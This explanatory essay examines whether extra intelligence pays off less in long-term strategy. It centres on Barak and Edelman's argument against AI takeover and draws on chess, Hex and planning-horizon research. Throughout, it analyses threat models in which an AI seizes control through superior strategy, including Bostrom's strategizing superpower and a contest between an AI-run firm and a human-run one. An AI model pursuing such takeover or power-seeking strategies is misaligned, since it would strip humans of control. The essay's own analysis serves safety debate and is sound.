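# Diminishing returns to intelligence in long-term goal setting and strategic planning

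## The claim and the terms it uses

The claim that intelligence has diminishing returns in long-term planning is disputed in AI forecasting. People who accept it think extra intelligence helps a great deal with tasks such as designing a bridge or writing a program, but much less with choosing a company's or a country's course for the next ten years. The claim matters for AI safety because in many accounts of how humans could lose control of AI, the AI wins through superior strategy. If superior strategy gives little advantage over the long term, those accounts need another explanation of how the AI would win.

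In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive, with AI systems working as her engineers and advisers. The other is run entirely by AI. They ask how large an advantage the all-AI firm would have.

They chose this contest because they thought the usual comparison, humans against AIs, was the wrong one. A chess player faces the engine alone, but people defending a company or a country would use every tool they had, including AI that writes code or predicts how proteins fold. An AI trying to take over would have to beat humans equipped with the AI tools of their day. Barak and Edelman expected such an AI to have a small advantage as a chief executive, if any.

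### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman classify goals by when people can judge the quality of the work. A short-term goal ends in a product that people can judge on its own merits when it is delivered, such as a program, a bridge design, an artwork or a scientific paper. With a long-term goal, nobody can judge the pursuit with confidence until the strategy has run its course. Picking stocks today for the best return next week is a short-term goal. Finding the strategy that will maximise a company's market value over ten years, or a country's GDP over a generation, is a long-term goal.

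The time a goal spans is a poor guide to whether it counts as short-term or long-term. Designing a bridge that must stand for decades counts as short-term, because engineers can test the design against standard measures of load-bearing before construction. Winning a game of chess also counts as short-term, even though a player may give up her queen for an advantage that arrives many moves later.

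Elsewhere the essay uses another criterion, that a long-term goal requires planning over large scales of time, complexity and number of agents, as taking over the world would. The two criteria mostly pick out the same goals, but science is harder to classify. One commenter objected that mathematicians and engineers also pursue long programmes. Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Perelman turned it into a proof.

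Barak has since made a similar point on his blog, Windows on Theory. *Math after AI* (2026) argues against replacing human scientists with artificial scholarly communities, partly because the applications of basic science arrive so late and so unpredictably that nobody could soon verify whether the replacement was working. His example is the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that number theory and relativity had no use in war. Public-key cryptography later relied on number theory, and GPS on relativity. So it seems best to apply the labels "short-term" and "long-term" to goals rather than professions, since the same person may be responsible for both a short-term product, such as a paper, and a long-term decision, such as which field to spend twenty years on.

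The horizon of a decision is how far ahead its intended consequences lie. One can measure it in time or in dependent steps, meaning steps that each need the earlier ones to have worked, and the two measures can differ greatly. Buying a thirty-year bond and holding it is a single step with a horizon of thirty years, while a chess game may take eighty moves but only a few hours.

### Choosing an aim, planning towards it, carrying it out

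People call several kinds of work "strategy". Goal setting is choosing which intermediate aims to pursue, such as market share before profit. Planning is working out the steps to a given aim, such as selling one product at a loss for two years to win customers. Execution is carrying out those steps, from updating price lists to running the warehouse. An agent could be superb at planning and execution and still have ordinary judgement about which aims are worth pursuing.

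Barak and Edelman grow more doubtful about AI as the work moves from execution towards goal setting. They see strong evidence that AI will be very useful for low-level decisions once somebody has set the high-level strategy. They find it plausible, on less evidence, that AI could also advise the human who sets the strategy, by simulating the effects of a decision and explaining which measurable quantity it would improve.

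Barak and Edelman doubt the value of an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short explanation. They compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves, with an answer to every possible reply. The firm's owners would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to get anything out of it. The "three-dimensional chess" in the essay's full title refers to this kind of strategy. Barak and Edelman add that when great executives go by gut feeling, the feeling is often about goal setting, meaning which metrics matter most (market share or short-term profit, for instance), more than about particular decisions.

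Having a long-term goal is different from being good at reaching one. Barak and Edelman define an agent as having a goal if pursuit of that goal is the simplest explanation of its actions in hindsight. A reader who replied to them on the forum LessWrong distinguished between long-term goals, long-term planning, and long-term capabilities, which are the ability to push the distant future reliably in a chosen direction. The distinction matters because an AI might have a long-term goal, plan no better than a person, and still gather money and influence, which help with nearly any goal.

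### Four claims under one name

Barak and Edelman use "intelligence" to mean the ability to take in information and reason from it to decisions. They expect AI to excel at processing large amounts of information quickly, and they treat IQ scores as a rough measure of that ability. They accept that intelligence includes more than this.

Write V(I, h) for the result that an agent of intelligence I achieves on average when it pursues a goal with horizon h. Returns to intelligence diminish if each further equal increase in I adds less to V than the one before. It is easy to slide from there into stronger claims, of which there are at least three:

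- Flattening: at any one horizon, V rises by less with each equal step d in intelligence. In symbols, V(I + 2d, h) − V(I + d, h) is smaller than V(I + d, h) − V(I, h).
- The horizon claim: the gain from a given step in intelligence, V(I + d, h) − V(I, h), shrinks as h grows.
- The human-ceiling claim: on long-term strategy, capable humans are already close to the best that any intelligence could do. For large h, V hardly rises however far I climbs above the human level.
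- The competition claim: an AI pursuing long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over humans who have AI for their short-term goals.

Diminishing returns to intelligence do not imply the horizon claim. Suppose V equals the horizon h times the square root of intelligence I. At a horizon of 1, raising I from 100 to 121 adds one point to V, and the next 21 units add about 0.92. At a horizon of 10, the increase from 100 to 121 adds ten points. In this example, returns to intelligence diminish at every horizon, but the same increase in intelligence is worth more at longer horizons.

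Returns to intelligence can flatten and still leave the more intelligent party with a large advantage. Barak and Edelman illustrate diminishing returns with the example of talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy, where being much cleverer seems to help little. A reader replied that a human is still clearly better at getting the bone than another dog would be, since a human can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more.

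The horizon claim also does not put a ceiling at the human level. If the result V equals intelligence I divided by the horizon h, an extra unit of intelligence adds a tenth as much at a horizon of 10 as at a horizon of 1, but it always adds something. An agent with a thousand times human intelligence gets a thousand times the human result at both horizons.

Some readers still took the essay to assert the ceiling. One restated the argument to Barak and Edelman as the view that humans are close to optimal on long-term strategic tasks. The reader allowed that this might be stronger than what they meant, and called it clearly false. The reader estimated that the head of Amazon can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, all of them other people's summaries, and argued that an AI in the same job could read the underlying records directly, about 7.5 orders of magnitude faster, and would surely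 find patterns that no summary preserves. That is a guess about what the records contain, but anyone who claims there is a ceiling has to deny it.

Barak and Edelman did offer support for something close to a ceiling. If humans were still below the point where returns diminish, they replied, then people with much more processing ability than average should have a distinct advantage as leaders, and they saw no sign of one. They also drew an analogy from the theory of computation. Simple computing devices differ in what they can compute, but past a certain threshold a device becomes universal, meaning that with enough memory and time it can compute whatever any other universal device can. From then on, its limits depend on the resources of the whole system rather than the sophistication of each part. Barak and Edelman think humans crossed a threshold of this kind, and that language, printing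 and the internet have since let people pool their abilities. They therefore do not expect a further threshold that would put AI as far above humans as humans are above other animals, though they conceded that they could not rule one out. The analogy is weaker than it may look, because universality concerns what a machine can compute eventually. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in reply that one universal computer can be vastly more efficient than another, and a firm competing with a rival has limited time.

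The competition claim could fail even if the human-ceiling claim is true. The human chief executive might pick strategies as well as any mind could, but her firm can still lose if her AI tools don't reliably do what she asks. One reader, with ChatGPT in mind, suggested that an AI with the same abilities built in might not have this problem. A tiny edge in strategy might also decide some contests.

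It could also hold without the others. In the discussion, one author allowed that smarter chief executives might well improve their firms' results, but suggested that an ordinary chief executive could achieve the same improvement with advanced short-term AI. Barak later gave an argument that does not depend on diminishing returns, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025). He writes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everybody else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a pariah state. He grants that humanity would be doomed if a lone superintelligence set out to destroy it. Where many actors have superintelligent AI, he expects safety to depend on whether the defenders have more of it than the attackers. Unlike the contest between the two firms, this one has superintelligent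 AI on both sides.

The essay also leaves open how much the human must decide for a firm to count as human-led, and the answer changes what the competition claim predicts. The reader with the Amazon example put a dilemma to Barak and Edelman about such a firm. If its short-term AIs write reports and the human leader weighs them, then a leader who could absorb a million times as much ought to do better. If the AIs' analyses together already settle the strategy, then the human is superfluous and the firm has built a long-term planner out of short-term AIs.

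### Why the horizon claim needs a scale

The horizon claim compares gains on different tasks, and which gain is larger can depend on how one measures them. In an example with invented scores, three agents of low, middle and high ability, equally spaced, each attempt a short task and a long one.

| | Low | Middle | High | Gain, low to middle | Gain, middle to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 60 | 80 | 90 | 20 points (33%) | 10 points (12.5%) |
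| Long task | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 5 points (50%) | 2.5 points (17%) |

Returns diminish at the same rate on both tasks, since the move from middle to high ability adds half as many points as the move from low to middle. The horizon claim is true here if we measure gains in points, because ability adds 20 and then 10 points on the short task, but 5 and then 2.5 on the long one. It is false if we measure gains as a percentage of the weaker agent's score, because they are then 33% and 12.5% on the short task, but 50% and 17% on the long one.

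The right measure depends on how scores determine the payoff. If a point is worth a million dollars on either task, the owner of a firm should assign her most able agent to the short task. If two rivals divide a market in proportion to their scores, the middle agent gets 57% of the market against the low agent on the short task and 60% on the long task, so greater ability is a slightly bigger advantage on the long task.

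The scale for intelligence is also a problem, because "equal increase" has no meaning until somebody picks a unit. One of the authors suggested in the discussion that the power of AI systems grows roughly with the logarithm of their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which sounds like steeply diminishing returns. A reader replied to Barak and Edelman with the example of computer chips, whose history can look like diminishing returns or the opposite. Progress looks logarithmic because each further improvement takes exponentially more effort than the last, yet twice as many years of work yields computers more than ten times as efficient.

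### The argument of the essay

Barak and Edelman spread their reasoning over a thought experiment and six technical claims. The part that concerns intelligence and planning runs like this:

1. Long-run outcomes in large systems full of interacting people are unpredictable, even for an agent with superior powers of analysis.
2. Elaborate plans, which depend on long branching chains of moves and counter-moves, therefore gain little over simple ones.
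3. The leaders of companies and countries are not the most intelligent people available, as one would expect them to be if this ability were the key to leading well.
4. Skill at long horizons is hard to train into an AI, because the useful signal from a late reward may shrink exponentially with the number of steps before it.
5. So the advantage of AI over humans will lie mainly in shorter tasks, whose products people can evaluate.

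The essay's first figure illustrates how unpredictability is supposed to limit the value of skill. Barak and Edelman call it a cartoon, and it isn't based on measurements. It shows how feasible it is to predict events at each horizon and how much ability it takes to predict them about as well as anyone could. As the horizon grows, events become more uncertain, and predicting them well takes more skill and data. But many real systems become unpredictable past some finite horizon. Beyond that point, a sophisticated agent does no better than a baseline, a simple rule such as "the average recurs". Following such a rule takes only modest skill, so the ability worth having rises with the horizon and then drops.

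A reader's reply to Barak and Edelman improves on their account. The reader argued that even very chaotic systems tend to have some structure that is not obvious, and that finding good rules of thumb is itself a skill, so the ability needed for the best possible prediction probably keeps rising with the horizon. The benefit of a little more intelligence, however, peaks at intermediate horizons, where good predictions exist but are hard to make. At short horizons, two agents of different ability both predict well, and at long horizons even the best possible forecast is poor, so in both cases their predictions differ little in quality.

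This version fits Barak and Edelman's own summary, which describes a "sweet spot" at a not-too-long horizon. It also makes the horizon claim, read literally, false at short horizons, where lengthening the horizon makes intelligence more valuable. The claim worth arguing about applies beyond the peak, so much depends on whether the peak is at a week, a year or twenty years, which can't be determined from a cartoon.

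Barak and Edelman's competition claim also needs premises beyond those about planning. They reason that humans lose control only if all the powerful AIs in several key domains have long-term goals. Otherwise, people can rely on AIs with short-term goals and give up little by doing so. They therefore also claim that engineers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, that training on short-term objectives will produce powerful AIs, and that such training will not reliably produce a long-term goal unless the goal is somehow connected with the objective.

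The claim challenges an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would be particularly important for an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing is the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Bostrom defines all six relative to other agents, so an AI has the strategizing superpower only if it plans better than its rivals, however good its planning is in absolute terms.

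Barak and Edelman accept much of the list. They see hacking, technology research and economic productivity as work for engineers, scientists and middle managers, and think AI may well assist or replace people in these jobs without ending up in charge. They think an AI's efforts to amplify its own intelligence could run into hardware limits, and they are sceptical about manipulation. They set out to deny the strategizing superpower, arguing that strategies too intricate for humans to follow bring poor returns in an unpredictable world.

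Barak and Edelman denied less than their title might suggest. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build AI that makes plans and carries them out over years. In the discussion, one of them wrote that an AI chief executive need not be inferior to a human one, but would not dominate her the way a chess engine dominates a human player. They expected AI to surpass human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery. They also expected people to use AI for warfare and manipulation, but set those dangers aside as real but separate. They thought their claims were more likely true than false, and told readers on LessWrong that the essay fit Barak's views more closely than Edelman's.

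## How far ahead it pays to search

Board games are a good place to start testing the claim because they remove much of what makes long-term planning hard. A player knows from the rules exactly what each move does, and so has a perfect model of the game. Researchers can also replay a contest thousands of times with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a company. They usually change the amount of computation, which is only one part of intelligence but can be measured exactly.

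### The cost of looking ahead

A chess program looks ahead to positions that might arise and estimates how good each one is, for instance by counting pieces. The possible continuations branch at every ply, which is one move by one player. With b options at each ply, a search d plies deep reaches about b^d positions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example with ten options per ply, where looking four plies ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six plies ahead takes a million.

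Depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of computation. With C evaluations, a program can search to a depth of log C divided by log b. In the ten-option example, a hundred times as much computation adds two plies, whether the program was already searching four plies ahead or forty.

Programmers can make b smaller by making the program skip unpromising moves. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth*, Ed Schröder put the effective number of options in his engine ProDeo at roughly two, so each extra ply roughly doubles the search time. This makes deep searches much faster, but depth still grows only logarithmically with search time.

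So we can tell without experiments that returns to computation diminish steeply when measured by search depth. But players search in order to win, and we need experiments to find out how much another ply improves their chances.

### What another ply is worth

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The expected score is 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200, and 91% with 400.

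In the early 1980s experimenters began playing chess programs against copies of themselves that searched one ply deeper. At first the benefit did not taper off with depth, though nearly everyone had expected it to. Ken Thompson's program Belle gained an average of 246 Elo points per ply between depths of three and eight. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) summarized the experiments up to then, in which the deeper program scored about 80% against the shallower one and the improvement seemed constant. In Othello and checkers, however, each extra ply helped less than the one before.

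Junghanns and colleagues thought that chess had diminishing returns too, and suspected that the programs' frequent errors and the unusual length of games between near-identical opponents were hiding them. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, was not persuaded. He argued that earlier matches had included too few games to show a clear trend. Most had between 16 and 80, and he calculated that detecting a trend would take at least 1,000 per match.

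Heinz then ran matches of that size with Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs of the time. The version searching seven plies scored 72.5% against the version searching six, a lead of 169 Elo points. The lead shrank with each further ply, to 84 points at twelve plies against eleven. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that returns to extra search diminish, at least for this program playing against itself.

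Most of the decline came from an increase in draws. The deeper program lost about 11% of its games at nearly every depth, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% while draws rose from 31% to 52%. Among games with a winner, the deeper program won 81% at six plies against five and 75% at twelve against eleven. The extra ply therefore remained useful in those games, but there were fewer of them, as one would expect if both sides were making fewer mistakes that the other could punish.

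Deeper search also kept changing which moves the programs chose. In experiments that Heinz describes, Crafty searched 347 positions up to fourteen plies deep. Even at the greatest depths, each additional ply led it to choose a new move in about 15% to 17% of positions. A program can keep finding moves it rates higher at depths where the improvements no longer decide many games.

How fast the returns to deeper search diminish also depends on the value of the position and on how well the engine evaluates positions. Guid and Bratko found this by running three chess engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games.

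People also disagree about which depths to compare. A contributor quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki argued that six plies against five is a 20% advantage in depth, so the fair comparison at greater depth is twelve against ten. Heinz didn't play that match, but adding his results for twelve against eleven and eleven against ten gives about 185 points, more than the 159 he measured for six against five. By this standard Fritz shows no diminishing returns. But each extra ply multiplies the work by b, so a two-ply advantage takes b squared times the work, and returns still fall relative to the computation used.

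### How the scale decides the verdict

Edward Felten, a computer scientist, published a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings from the 1980s to the late 2010s on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. The ratings rose in almost a straight line, while computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. Felten concluded that exponential improvement in the inputs had produced only linear improvement in the output. He argued that if designing better machines is like chess, machines that design their successors will not set off an intelligence explosion.

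Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and with a gain of 246 points in Go. They attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power. That probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were improving their algorithms over the same years. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

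The table assumes a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase and compares a program with faster versions of itself on three scales connected by the Elo formula.

| Computation | Elo gain | Expected score against the original | Ratio of points won to points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 10× | 242 | 80% | 4 |
| 100× | 484 | 94% | 16 |
| 1,000× | 726 | 98.5% | 65 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same 242 Elo points, so progress in Elo looks linear over time if computation grows tenfold at regular intervals. Measured in expected score, the first tenfold increase adds 30 percentage points and the third adds about 4, so progress looks nearly finished. The ratio of points won to points lost rises by more with each tenfold increase. Elo plotted against computation on a linear scale is a logarithmic curve that flattens fast, since the first 242 points take 9 extra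 units of computation and the third 242 points take 900.

All of these descriptions are correct. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), which studies programs that teach themselves four board games, states that playing strength grows as a power of computation and that Elo is proportional to the logarithm of strength. Strength here is defined so that the ratio between two players' strengths gives their expected ratio of wins to losses. Felten called Elo the natural measure of skill, and it is for ranking players. But a firm competing for a contract may care more about its chance of winning that contract, which expected score measures better.

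Scores with a maximum must flatten near the top. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes this pattern in AI benchmarks where models get more computation to work on each problem. Between about 20% and 80% correct, each further percentage point multiplies the computation required by a roughly constant factor. The curve then flattens because scores can't exceed 100%.

The choice of scale also explains the computer-chip example that a reader gave Barak and Edelman, in which progress looks logarithmic only if one measures years of research on a linear scale and efficiency on a logarithmic one. The reader suggested avoiding this problem by asking how many smaller models would do as much useful work as a given number of larger ones, and guessed that doubling a model's size is worth more than having four times as many copies. One of the authors replied that four copies would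 also need about as much computation as one model of double the size. If the guess and the reply are both right, a larger model does more useful work than smaller ones using the same amount of computation.

### Longer games

We can use Hex to test whether the gain from extra computation shrinks as games get longer, because its board can be any size, unlike a chess board. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A game lasts at most 9 moves on a 3×3 board and 81 on a 9×9 board.

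Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards of these sizes and every size between. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and rated them by having them play each other. On every board, even the best programs played at random below a minimum amount of training computation. Above it, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points to the best rating, until play was perfect.

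In the rising part of the curve, a player with twice the computation of its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Twice the resources therefore brought about two wins for every loss, so by this measure returns did not diminish until the players came close to perfection. Jones points out that the same thing happens in a very crude contest, where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. He suggests that Hex programs may in effect pick the best strategy from a pool whose size is proportional to their computation, but says the match may be a coincidence.

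Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computation needed to improve on random play by 4, and the computation needed for perfect play by 7. At that rate, perfect play takes about 120,000 times as much computation on the largest board as on the smallest. But the gap in skill between random and perfect play also widened by 500 Elo points with each step in board size, and the gain from a tenfold increase in computation stayed the same.

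This is evidence against the horizon claim in cases where the model of the world is perfect. In Hex, lengthening the game doesn't reduce the gain from a given multiple of computation. It raises the amount of computation needed before gains begin, and increases the total gain possible. However, a larger board has more options per move as well as more moves, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Jones also fitted a single slope to all the boards, which assumes some of the similarity between them, although curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

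The claim that capable humans are close to the best possible is also false for games like chess. The best engine in July 2021 was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached, according to Thompson and colleagues. By the Elo formula, the human champion at his peak would have scored about 2% of the points against it. If capable humans are close to the best possible at running companies, it can't be because they are good at searching deep trees.

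### Skill without more depth

A player can improve by looking further ahead or by judging positions better, and a player with better judgment needs less search to play equally well. Jones found that a Hex program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play.

Human players improve in several ways at once. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4×9 board. They fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, such as pieces in a row, leaves out some features at random, and builds a tree of likely continuations. They used the length of the best sequence of moves in that tree to estimate how many moves ahead the player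 was thinking.

Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents and gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers credited 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move in total. The same two changes appeared in data from 1,000 users of a mobile app, who also got better at judging positions.

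In a second experiment, thirty people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead but did not play any better. The fitted model suggests that they also overlooked more features of the board when they had longer to think, and that this cancelled the benefit of the extra search.

In AI systems based on language models, even a little search can matter a great deal. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model questions that it could answer by following several links through a network of facts. They supplied a part of the network that was certain to contain the answer. One version of the model chose whichever link looked best at each step, and another first tried out where each link led. Accuracy fell for both as the number of links grew, but more slowly for the version that looked ahead. Much of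 the loss in accuracy came from the first choice. When the researchers forced every version to make the correct first step, they all did equally well.

With a reliable map, looking ahead became more valuable as the route got longer. Outside games, most planners have to make their own map from limited experience.

### Planning with a wrong model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with long-term goals can get better results from shorter plans, even when computation is unlimited.

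In a simple model of planning, an agent moves between states and collects rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as one now, so the agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 100 when γ is 0.99 and 2 when γ is 0.5. The true goal sets the discount factor used to judge the agent's results, γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a smaller γ.

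The agent doesn't know how its world works. It tries each action a few times, records what follows, and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Then it computes the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, for that estimated world. An agent with γ at 0 takes the largest immediate reward, so a mistaken belief about what happens next cannot mislead it. As γ rises, the plan depends more on the estimates. If the agent has tried an action five times and got lucky each time, it will expect the same luck every time a long plan uses that action.

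Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. A very flexible curve fitted to a few data points will match them closely, including their chance patterns, and predict new points badly. In planning, policies correspond to the curves. With γ at 0, only one policy can be the best, regardless of how actions lead to states. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be the best, depending on how actions lead to states. A longer horizon therefore gives the agent more policies to choose from, and more chances to pick one that suits only the chance patterns in its data.

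They prove an upper limit on how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy. The limit is the sum of two costs:

- Short sight: R × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ))
- Model error: (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2SAP/δ) / 2n)

R is the largest possible reward, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and P the number of policies that could be the best at that γ. The agent has seen the result of each action in each state n times, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Raising γ lowers the loss from short sight to zero but raises the loss from model error, so the sum is usually smallest at an intermediate γ. More data reduces only the loss from model error, and so favours a longer horizon.

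Jiang and colleagues found support for this in experiments on 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions each. They set γ_eval at 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of a hundred steps, and the agents learned from 5 to 50 short runs. On average, the best planning γ rose with the amount of data but never exceeded about 0.65, a horizon of about three steps.

The gap is so large partly because they chose small random worlds, where an action's effects fade after a few moves and a planner who ignores the distant future loses little. Such a planner would lose more in a world where an early choice permanently rules out later ones. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari later identified features of the world's rewards and dynamics that determine how much a shallow planner can lose when its model is accurate.

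Even perfect information about the future stops being useful beyond some horizon. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) defines an "effective planning horizon" for a battery owner who buys and sells electricity, beyond which knowing more about the future adds nothing to profit. The paper distinguishes this from the best horizon under uncertainty. A company might ignore 2045 because it can't foresee it, or because nothing about 2045 would change what it should do today. Better forecasting would help only in the first case.

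Recent AI systems that learn their own models of the world also plan over short horizons. In *HaM-World* (2026), one such system did best on four simulated control tasks when it planned 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at its usual six. The system replans after every step using what it has just observed, so it can pursue a long task through a series of short plans. A chief executive who revises her strategy every quarter works in much the same way.

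### Simple rules against optimisation

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent much of his career collecting rules that involve hardly any planning and still beat elaborate methods. One is called "take the best". Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is a national capital. If that clue distinguishes the two, they go with it and ignore everything else. Otherwise, they move on to the next most reliable clue.

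Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared take the best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on twenty real data sets. On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take the best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take the best only to 71%. Take the best used between two and three clues on average, while regression used nearly eight. Jiang and colleagues describe the same pattern, with steps in place of clues.

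In finance theory, an investor should estimate the average return of every asset and how the returns move together, then compute the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. The simple alternative is to put an equal share in each asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested fourteen optimising methods on seven sets of market data, and none consistently beat equal shares. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50, whereas investors often use five or ten years.

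Replying to critics of the essay by Barak and Edelman, one of the two defended simple strategies on similar grounds. He argued that a business can give up profit for growth but, unlike a chess player who sacrifices a queen, needs measurable progress on something along the way. He also appealed to the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics with theorems that connect a rule's complexity to its sensitivity to noise.

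A small example illustrates such theorems. Suppose a decision depends on 21 yes-or-no facts, and each report of a fact has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the right decision is to act when most of the true answers are yes, a planner who applies that rule to the reports will decide correctly about 80% of the time. Now suppose the planner should act when the number of true yes answers is odd. A single error reverses the decision, so the planner will be right only 50.5% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. If good long-term strategy resembles the odd-number rule, planners with imperfect information may gain almost nothing by planning.

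Vanessa Kosoy, whose criticism he was answering, was suspicious of the appeal to these theorems unless someone made the claim more rigorous. She argued that the world contains processes on many timescales, and that a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to the fast ones. A company that wants to be selling electric cars in fifteen years can know it will need batteries without predicting next month's sales. The theorems show that fragile rules do badly under noise, but not that all intelligent long-term plans are fragile.

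### Whether a more intelligent agent can choose the simple rule

An intelligent agent can choose a simple method when a complicated one does worse, so these results don't show that intelligence is useless or harmful in long-term planning. For example, an investor who understands why optimised portfolios fail can split their money equally across all the available assets.

Agents can choose how far ahead to plan with fairly simple techniques. Jiang and colleagues had their agent set aside part of the data, plan with the rest at several values of γ, and keep the value that did best on the held-out part. At every amount of data, the agent did nearly as well as with the best fixed γ, without being given that value in advance. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns where its model is unreliable and plans less far ahead there than in familiar situations.

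In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility for an ideal agent, one that updates its beliefs correctly and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. This is because the agent can always ignore what it learns, so it changes its decision only when the change looks like an improvement.

Suppose a firm can launch a product with an even chance of gaining 10 million dollars or losing 12 million. The expected result is a loss of 1 million, so the firm does nothing and gets zero. If it can run a free market test that is right 70% of the time, it will launch only when the test is favourable, with an expected gain of 3.4 million. A favourable result comes up half the time, so the test is worth 1.7 million on average. A test that was right only half the time would be worth nothing, but it would do no harm, because the firm would ignore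 it.

Real agents don't fully meet Good's conditions. Thinking takes time, and rivals who know what an agent has learned may change their behaviour in ways that leave the agent worse off. The theorem also calculates expected utility from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that starts with badly mistaken beliefs can learn something true and act worse. The standard optimising investor violates the conditions by treating rough estimates as certain. An ideal investor with ten years of data would know how little the data showed, and might well split the money almost equally.

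So the experiments with simple rules are evidence against elaborate planning more than against intelligence. Still, Good's theorem shows only that the more intelligent agent will do no worse, not that it will do better. If the AI-run firm and the human-run firm both work out that a simple rule is best, they will get the same results, and the horizon claim will be true of that decision. To gain an advantage, the AI needs a better model of the world than its rivals.

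Some evidence suggests that better models would make it useful to plan further ahead. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the best planning depth increased with more data in almost every random world. It also increased with more computation in a separate test, where the agent had an accurate simulator but could only sample some of the possible futures, and the number of samples was raised from 5,000 to 100,000. *POMRL* (2022) reports the same effect of data in agents that learn a series of related tasks.

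However, a model that predicts the next step better is not always better for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. The cause is uncertain because there were only three versions, and they also differed in how much of the past they took into account. But the result suggests that an AI could become much better at predicting the next step without becoming a better strategist.

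The human-ceiling claim depends on a stronger premise, that no intelligence could build models good enough to support longer plans. The portfolio results don't establish this, because the methods tested worked mainly from past returns. Several of the fourteen methods made sophisticated allowances for uncertainty and still failed to beat equal shares consistently, and no investor can wait 250 years for more data. But a more intelligent investor could also study the companies, their customers and their technology. Whether that would give a useful picture of the next ten years depends on how predictable those things are.

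## Unpredictable systems and the limits of foresight

Long-term planning depends on prediction, and Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns to intelligence over long horizons mainly because they think the ability to predict declines quickly. They call large real-world systems "chaotic", meaning that small differences in the present lead to large differences later. In a footnote, they say that this sensitivity is the crucial property and that they don't claim these systems meet the full mathematical definition of chaos.

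### The argument from chaos

The argument has four steps:

1. In many systems, small errors in our knowledge of the present grow exponentially into large errors about the future.
2. No measurement of the present is exact.
3. So past some horizon, the best possible forecast is a baseline such as the long-run average, which takes little skill to use.
4. Economies and societies behave in the same way.

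The first two steps lead to a formula for how long a forecast lasts. If an error starts at size δ and grows at rate λ, it reaches δe^(λt) after time t. The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest we can tolerate, which happens at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

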